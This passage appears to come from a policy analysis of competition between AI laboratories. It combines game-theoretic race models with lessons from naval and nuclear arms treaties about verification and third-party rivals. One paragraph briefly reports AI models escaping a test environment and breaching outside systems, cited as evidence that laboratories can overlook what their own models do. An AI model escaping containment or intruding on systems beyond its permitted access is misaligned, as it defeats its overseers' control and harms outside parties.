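The threshold for accepting a month of delay rises from 5.0% with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each new laboratory gives the others another rival from which to win the prize and reduces each laboratory's share of the industry's hazard. With four laboratories, each puts all the computing power it can into research, and adding a fifth has no further effect.

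These figures assume that the number of laboratories does not affect the industry's total hazard at a given speed. Gan also tests the assumption that each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard. In that case, laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises as their number grows from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms in a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Firms expect to gain from achieving the technology when there are fewer of them than this number, but when there are more, they race even though they expect a net loss from achieving it. Merging firms can improve welfare in some of the cases they study, but giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner.

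Merging laboratories could reduce rivalry but also speed up research. In Gan's comparison, going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, but it removes the third laboratory's chips along with its rivalry. If two equal laboratories merged and kept all their chips, their joint research could run about 1.4 times as fast as either one's alone. The country might then have a safer race at home and a larger lead over other countries, or it might use the extra speed to reach the dangerous stage sooner.

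A single laboratory that slows down reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. Milder restraint by one laboratory does no better. Cutting to 10% alone lowers the risk to 68%, while a common limit of 10% lowers it to 52%.

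In Gan's model, when one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each laboratory keeps anyway. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 8 for four. The prize in the main example is worth exactly 3 times that business, so with three laboratories, the other two would not react to a small slowdown by one. With more laboratories and the same prize, a small slowdown by one would tend to make the others speed up.

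Gan also uses the model to estimate what the White House Accord might do. If audits forced every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the three would still race, spending the remaining 75% on capability research, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

Firms would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that foreign rivals would get the findings too. This is a serious drawback for a country relying on its lead, since followers already get most of their progress from diffusion.

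Gan's model is also limited in that its laboratories are equal, fix their research shares once and never see who is ahead. It leaves out revenue earned during the race, although a firm that rents its chips to customers would lose less by slowing down. Real firms would probably race somewhat less hard than those in the model for that reason, but harder if they feared that a small lead could become permanent.

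### Hidden models and late notice

Firms watch one another mostly through released models, and they may have better ones they haven't released. "Cooperating Against Catastrophe" studies how this affects restraint between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while a safety threshold rises steadily but more slowly than the firms could develop. There is danger only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Firms that pace themselves stay level with the threshold and advance together.

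When both firms can see everything, they race if the danger is low. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the rival is not. In between, either can happen, and a firm that slows down is worse off if its rival never does. In one example, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead by letting the follower catch up before the two go on together.

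Now suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, L months after building it. A firm that stops pacing can then race for L months before its rival notices. If g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g) months of progress in that time, which it can keep. In the middle range of danger, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is below a critical value.

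That value depends on the stakes, and Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate it for real firms. For illustration, suppose a year of a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits by 65%, and a year of its rival's full-speed progress cuts them by a third. Suppose also that firms discount the future at 20% a year, that safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and that the danger is a constant hazard whenever the more advanced model is above the threshold.

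| Hazard per year above the safety threshold | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| below 5% | pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 6% | 4 months |
| 7% | 8 months |
| 8% | 12 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 25% or more | any length |

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that races ahead also endangers itself. Firms that think the danger is modest have the most to gain from openness. If the hazard is 6%, holding models back for six months would be enough to make pacing break down.

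Racing remains an equilibrium at every length of secrecy in the middle range, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could shorten the period of secrecy by tracking research inside a laboratory. This is the strongest argument for the September pledges, but it works only if the evaluator's findings reach the other firms, because a confidential report to the host company leaves its rivals as uncertain as before.

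"Racing to Ruin" reaches a similar conclusion for firms that stop for good. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed, and only the more advanced one creates risk. Past a certain level, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that level, because the firm that stops first knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. The argument extends to more than two firms.

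Even then, competing firms develop the technology further than one firm would. In one of the paper's examples, with a contest of moderate strength, two evenly matched firms continue for about 3.5 units of time, while a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9.

If each firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped, the first to stop stands still while the other gains on it and keeps adding to the danger. When the average delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. A shorter delay removes this equilibrium, but each firm still prefers to stop second, so both go past the level at which they would have stopped with perfect information. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

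Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop, whatever the risk. If trust is too low, two firms race to disaster no matter how quickly each learns what the other is doing. If trust is moderate, learning sooner can at first make things worse, because a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop on trust. Trust is harder to establish among more firms, because each has to believe that all the others are willing to stop.

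In these models, a disaster ends every firm's profits. A firm that expects to survive a disaster, or doubts that one is likely, has less reason to stop than the models imply.

### A government's responsibility for its firms

An agreement between states would need each government to control all of its firms. Some treaties already require this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for what its companies do in space, and the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. A comparable AI treaty would hold a government responsible for a breach by one laboratory, whether or not the government knew about it.

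The White House Accord would not prepare the United States for that. Under it, auditors and board committees check the companies, but the companies do not have to publish the results. It also covers only its six signatories, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft, two of the largest owners of data centres.

A government might easily fail to notice that a firm had broken a limit, since firms have missed what their own models were doing. OpenAI admitted that it was not monitoring the model that escaped its test environment, The Next Web reports. According to Axios, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached outside systems only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Neither case involved a limit on development, but a laboratory that can overlook an intrusion by its own model could also overlook a team that exceeded a training limit, and its government would know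 even less.

Having several firms also makes a country look less reliable to its partner. In Gan's two-country game, when monitoring is near the minimum, a country does better by cheating if it thinks the other is more than about 18% likely to cheat. If the American government fully intends to comply but each of five laboratories has an independent 4% chance of breaching the limit, the chance that at least one does is 18.5%. That is enough to tempt the other country to cheat, if it treats a firm's breach like the state's.

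A firm acting without its government would be slower than a national programme, so foreign inspectors would have more time to catch it. If the 12-month catch-up time is for a covert programme that uses all of the follower's chips, a single firm with a fifth of those chips would need 17.7 months by the simple version of Gan's formula. If the firm were as tempted to cheat as Gan's follower, deterring it would take about 0.022 findings a month, instead of the 0.032 needed to deter the full programme.

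| | One national programme | Five firms that might each breach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Response window (months) | 12 | 17.7 |
| Findings a month to deter each | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Total findings a month to deter all | 0.032 | 0.108 |
| Total to keep the chance of any success to 10% | 0.19 | 1.09 |

Each of the five firms is easier to deter than the state, but deterring all five takes over three times as much monitoring as deterring the state. Limiting the chance that at least one firm cheats successfully to 10% takes nearly six times as much.

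Counting chips or measuring the power use of data centres takes the same work however many firms rent the machines. Resident auditors, interviews and code reviews, however, have to cover every laboratory separately, and each visit risks exposing trade secrets to domestic rivals as well as to the foreign state. Firms may therefore resist inspections that their government has already accepted.

The government can do part of the enforcement itself, using its own inspectors and its power to fine a firm or cut off its chips. If a domestic regulator has a 50% chance of finding a firm's hidden programme in time and foreign inspectors have an independent 32% chance, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them finds it. A foreign state cannot rely on the domestic regulator, however, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a government has failed to find a programme or is protecting it.

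A treaty could allow for honest mistakes by giving a government, for example, two months to shut down an offending firm before the other parties treat the breach as the government's own. Against a lone firm with a fifth of the follower's chips, this would leave the other side nearly 16 months of its 17.7-month window. If the government were secretly behind the programme and had committed all its chips to it, the two months would cut the window from 12 months to 10, and deterrence would require about a fifth more monitoring.

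## How naval and nuclear agreements set margins against more than one rival

Governments had to plan against several rivals at once long before AI, first with battleships and then with nuclear weapons. Their margin was a surplus of ships or warheads, whereas the margin in an AI agreement is a number of spare months. They too had to decide whether to count rivals separately or together, and what to do about a state that refused to sign.

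### Britain's two-power standard

In March 1889, the British government told Parliament that the Royal Navy should be at least as strong as any two other navies combined. The next two strongest were then the French and the Russian. That year's Naval Defence Act provided £21.5 million for 70 ships, ten of them battleships. The standard allowed for a combined French and Russian fleet five years before the two countries completed an alliance.

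Britain's two-power standard, which called for a navy at least as strong as the next two combined, did not stop France and Russia from building more warships, and in 1894 Britain began another large programme. The standard became harder to defend once Germany and the United States had the next largest navies, because few ministers expected to fight the United States. Britain also improved its position more cheaply through agreements with Japan in 1902, France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which left it with fewer navies to plan against. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced a new standard of 60% more modern battleships than Germany alone.

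A leader with a 60% surplus over its largest rival can also match that rival and a second one combined, as long as the second has no more than 60% of the first one's strength. If the two rivals are equal, the leader needs a 100% surplus over each. The choice between setting the margin against the largest rival and setting it against both combined therefore matters most when a leader faces two near-peers.

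### Ratios for five navies

The Washington Treaty of 1922 replaced these national standards with ceilings for five powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain's ceiling was still higher than the combined ceilings of Japan and either France or Italy (490,000 tons), but lower than those of all three together (665,000 tons).

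Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and got 60%. Naval planners commonly assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. With Japan at 70%, the American fleet would have been only 1.43 times as strong. At 60% it was 1.67 times as strong, which was enough only if nearly all of it could go to the Pacific. Even a fairly weak second rival in the Atlantic could have left the United States without the required margin over Japan by tying down more than a tenth of the American fleet.

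Concessions to one party also led to concessions for others. When Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain wanted something in return. The treaty text reproduced by ibiblio allows the United States to complete two more ships, after which it has to scrap two older ones, and allows Britain to build two new ones.

The Washington Naval Treaty did little about states that had not signed it. Under Article XXI (text from the National Library of New Zealand), a party whose security suffered from a change of circumstances could only ask the others to meet and reconsider the terms. That was probably enough in 1922, because no state outside the treaty had a comparable fleet. The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

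Some parties cheated on the size of individual ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff found that it was more than a thousand tons over the limit. Britain seems to have let the matter drop, since one overweight cruiser changed very little. Germany later declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it was closer to 42,000. The ship's true size was much harder to establish than its existence.

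### What happened when an outsider's building triggered an increase

The London Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted them. France and Italy stayed out of that part, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 therefore allowed a party to exceed its limits if it thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. It had to tell the others how much it would add and why, but did not need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. The New Zealand archive Papers Past reproduces the article in full.

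Nobody used the clause for most of the treaty's life. Britain seems to have used it only in July 1936, to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The destroyer ceilings were 150,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 105,500 for Japan. Britain's response to one group of states therefore entitled two others to proportionate increases, of about 40,000 tons for the United States and 28,000 for Japan.

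Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany had a similar effect. It held the German fleet to 35% of the British one whatever other powers built, but when Britain expanded to keep up with Japan, Germany's allowance grew too. The cost of this is easy to work out. Suppose a state wants a fleet of size B that matches an outsider's fleet X plus the fleet of a treaty partner, and the treaty allows the partner a share ρ of B. Then B = X + ρB, so

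B = X / (1 − ρ).

| Partner's permitted share | Example | Tons needed for each ton the outsider adds |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Germany and Britain, 1935 | 1.5 |
| 60% | Japan and the United States, 1922 | 2.5 |
| 100% | Britain and the United States, 1922 | no amount is enough |

A state that accepts equality with one rival cannot also match that rival and a third state combined, because anything it builds to counter the third state increases what the rival is allowed to build.

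### Planning for Japan's absence in 1936

Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936, when the other powers refused it an equal ceiling. That March, Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty without Japan that dropped limits on total fleet size but kept limits on individual ships. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) deals with non-parties in far more detail than the earlier treaties had.

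The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Under Article 25, a party could also exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. That party had to notify the others and explain its reasons, and all of them would then consult to keep the departures small. After three months, each could go ahead. Under another article, a party's building within the limits did not count as a change of circumstances that released the others.

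The parties also blocked two of the ways members and outsiders could help each other. No party could build an oversized ship in its own yards for anyone, or transfer a warship to a foreign navy. Each had to give four months' notice before laying down any large warship.

Japan refused the 14-inch limit, so the higher one took effect automatically. Britain had already begun its new battleships with 14-inch guns and kept them because it thought a redesign would take too long. The United States benefited more from the automatic clause because it had designed its ships to take either size and could switch to 16 inches, which it did.

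In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the treaty limit. Japan declined to say. The three governments treated the refusal as enough reason to raise the limit, gave notice at the end of March that they would do so, and on 30 June agreed on 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 while no other continental European power went higher.

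Japan had started the *Yamato* the previous November, hidden behind screens. She displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and Western navies did not establish her real size until after the war. The clause kept the three parties to a common limit for another year, until war broke out in Europe, but that limit was 19,000 tons below the *Yamato*'s displacement. The first American ship built to it entered service in February 1943, 14 months after the *Yamato*. The United States could tolerate the delay and the underestimate because one larger battleship did not decide the balance between whole fleets.

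### British and French submarines in 1972

Nuclear negotiators first faced this problem over allies' forces. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of the SALT I accords that froze offensive missile launchers, allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines and the Soviet Union up to 62. Nine days before it was signed, the Soviet delegation stated that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 such submarines, with 800 launchers. If the allies added to the submarines they had or were building, the Soviet Union claimed the right to a "corresponding increase".

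The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. This matched Britain's four submarines and the five that France planned, each with 16 launchers. The American delegation replied that it did not accept the argument, and repeated this on 26 May, the day both sides signed.

The claim was never tested, because Britain and France did not go beyond nine submarines during the agreement's planned five years. Moscow already had the larger ceiling, which it described as only partial compensation for American advantages such as submarine bases abroad. The two sides could sign because they did not have to agree on the reason for the difference. Many American senators disliked the unequal ceilings and demanded equal limits in future agreements, which would have made it harder to compensate a rival quietly for another country's forces.

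In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union again demanded that British and French missiles be taken into account. The United States again refused, and the Soviet Union dropped the demand in 1986. It could do so safely because a few hundred British and French warheads could not threaten the survival of its arsenal of many thousands.

### China and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

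The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It placed no limits on other states, and its only remedy against an outsider was the right to withdraw. China went on to build a large force in those ranges. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other states to join the treaty, without success. In 2017 the head of the US Pacific Command told senators that about 95% of China's missiles would have broken the treaty if China had belonged to it.

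The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. Its official reason was a Russian missile that it judged to be in breach, but President Trump also named China when he announced the decision. Because there were two motives, the case cannot show that an outsider's build-up would have ended the treaty by itself. It is better evidence that a party can tolerate an unconstrained third state for a long time when it has another way to respond. The treaty covered only land-based launchers, so American ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of the same range.

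### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

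The United States objected that the treaty left out China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Chinese stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030, according to AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). Independent estimates support his account of the growth so far. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023, according to Tandon's *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (2026). At that rate, China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030, as Rubio expects.

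China's ambassador told a disarmament conference in Geneva that his country's arsenal was "not in the same league" as the largest, and that expecting China to join trilateral talks was unreasonable. TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* also quotes an American official who called talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council the natural next step. Those talks would include Britain and France, whose submarines Moscow had wanted to count in 1972.

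Trump met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that all five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor treaty. A freeze would hold China at a fraction of the American and Russian totals, and China has given that inequality as its reason for refusing.

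New START had no equivalent of Article 21, so a party worried about an outsider could only stay or leave. With such a clause, the United States could have added warheads in response to China's growth and kept the rest of the treaty. But New START set equal limits, so if the United States had added 450 warheads, a proportionate increase would have allowed Russia to add 450 too.

### Do two near-equals require a larger force?

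In 2023, a commission that Congress set up to review American nuclear strategy concluded that the country needed to prepare for Russia and China together, with a force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both" (The Washington Times, 2023). In a paper in Weaver and Woolf's *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (2024), Greg Weaver similarly concludes that the United States may need more deployed warheads than New START allowed. He argues that it has to deter both large-scale aggression and limited nuclear attacks by both countries at the same time, because one might attack while American forces were busy with the other.

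The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* puts the required US force at about 2,400 deployed warheads, 55% more than the New START limit. Russia's limit under that treaty and the 1,000 warheads that Washington expects China to have by 2030 add up to 2,550, though those two figures do not count quite the same thing.

Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, argue that the extra demand for warheads comes from U.S. targeting choices. American strategy includes destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons to limit the damage in a war, so every new silo is another target, and a second rival's targets add to the first's. If planners assign two warheads to each of 300 new Chinese silos, they need 600 more warheads, nearly two-fifths of the New START limit, and none of these can also cover Russian targets.

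Glaser and colleagues would instead threaten an attacker's industry and economic infrastructure, which they believe would take far fewer missiles and deter more convincingly. China's new silos add no targets under this approach, and the number of warheads required depends on how many would survive an attack. Acton (2025) makes the case at greater length in *Optimal Deterrence*, arguing that rivals' nuclear forces are too hard to destroy for the present strategy of targeting them to bring much benefit, and that this strategy drives an arms race.

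The obvious weakness is that a country may not believe a threat to destroy its industry in response to a small nuclear strike. American policymakers have long wanted graduated options for that case, and advocates of a larger force want more flexible weapons as well as more of them. But a force can become more flexible without growing, and the commission left open whether the force should be larger or only different.

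In Foreign Affairs' *In Denial?*, from 2025, the defenders of a new approach answer that China and Russia are the ones expanding and introducing new kinds of weapon. The Atlantic Council article, however, reports testimony by Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, that the United States has time to prepare. It also reports an argument that the country has warheads to spare. In 2013 the Obama administration judged that the deployed force could shrink by up to a third, or about 517 of 1,550 warheads, which is not far short of China's present arsenal.

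According to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, whether the present US force is enough depends on China's plans and on what the United States wants its weapons to do, and neither is settled. The paper recommends pursuing arms control now, because a build-up would bring no bargaining leverage in the near term. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, expect the American arsenal to lose power whatever Washington does, especially the power to reassure allies that the United States will defend them.

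Glaser and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about totals, as the fleet formula shows. If Russia matches each American increase, the United States can never outnumber Russia and China combined, so a larger force would need some other justification. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber them combined. The objection to larger totals does not defeat the case for different weapons, or for a modest reserve in case one rival attacks during a war with the other.

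### Where AI differs from ships and warheads

A secure retaliatory force can make a second rival manageable, because submarines that survive a Russian attack can also retaliate against China. An AI leader has no equivalent unless it could recover after a rival's advance. Glaser and colleagues' argument therefore applies to AI only if a temporary lead is not decisive.

A surplus of resources does not give the same protection in AI either. The American share of AI computing power would easily have met the two-power standard, yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind, because a follower can copy methods. Copying could not turn a small navy into a large one. A ban on transfers, like the 1936 ban on transferring warships to foreign navies, would also be harder to enforce for AI, because a model can cross a border as a file, while everyone could see a warship leaving port.

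Warships were also slow to build and hard to hide. Britain could count the keels in foreign yards, and the parties to the 1936 treaty had four months' notice of each other's new keels. War on the Rocks similarly contrasts missile silos, which are fixed and distinctive, with biological fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or weapons. Large AI clusters fall somewhere in between, because they are easy to spot but, as with fermenters, it is harder to tell what they are being used for. Even with warships, both outsiders and treaty parties could hide how far they had exceeded the limits, as the *Yamato* and the *Bismarck* show.

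The difference in speed would matter most if an AI agreement copied Article 25. Its three months of notice and consultation equaled about 6% of the four years Japan took to build the *Yamato*. In Gan's main example, they would use up a quarter of the 12-month response window and move the agreement's last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 7.

A clause like the one that automatically raised the gun limit from 14 to 16 inches would avoid most of that delay. An AI agreement could set a cap on training runs that rises by a fixed amount if a non-party trains a model above it, or if a state with a large stock of chips refuses to say whether it has. The parties could then respond to the outsider without abandoning every limit. But they would have to prepare for the higher cap in advance, as the United States did with its gun turrets and Britain did not.

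Such a clause is risky because each increase in the cap gives every party's researchers more to work with, including the main rival's. Under equal limits, a leader that raised the cap to answer a third state would raise it by the same amount for its main rival, just as Article 21 would have raised the limit on Japanese destroyers. If the leader can slow the outsider by cutting off its chips, it has good reason to try that first. Naval powers had no comparable control over a state that could make its own steel and guns.
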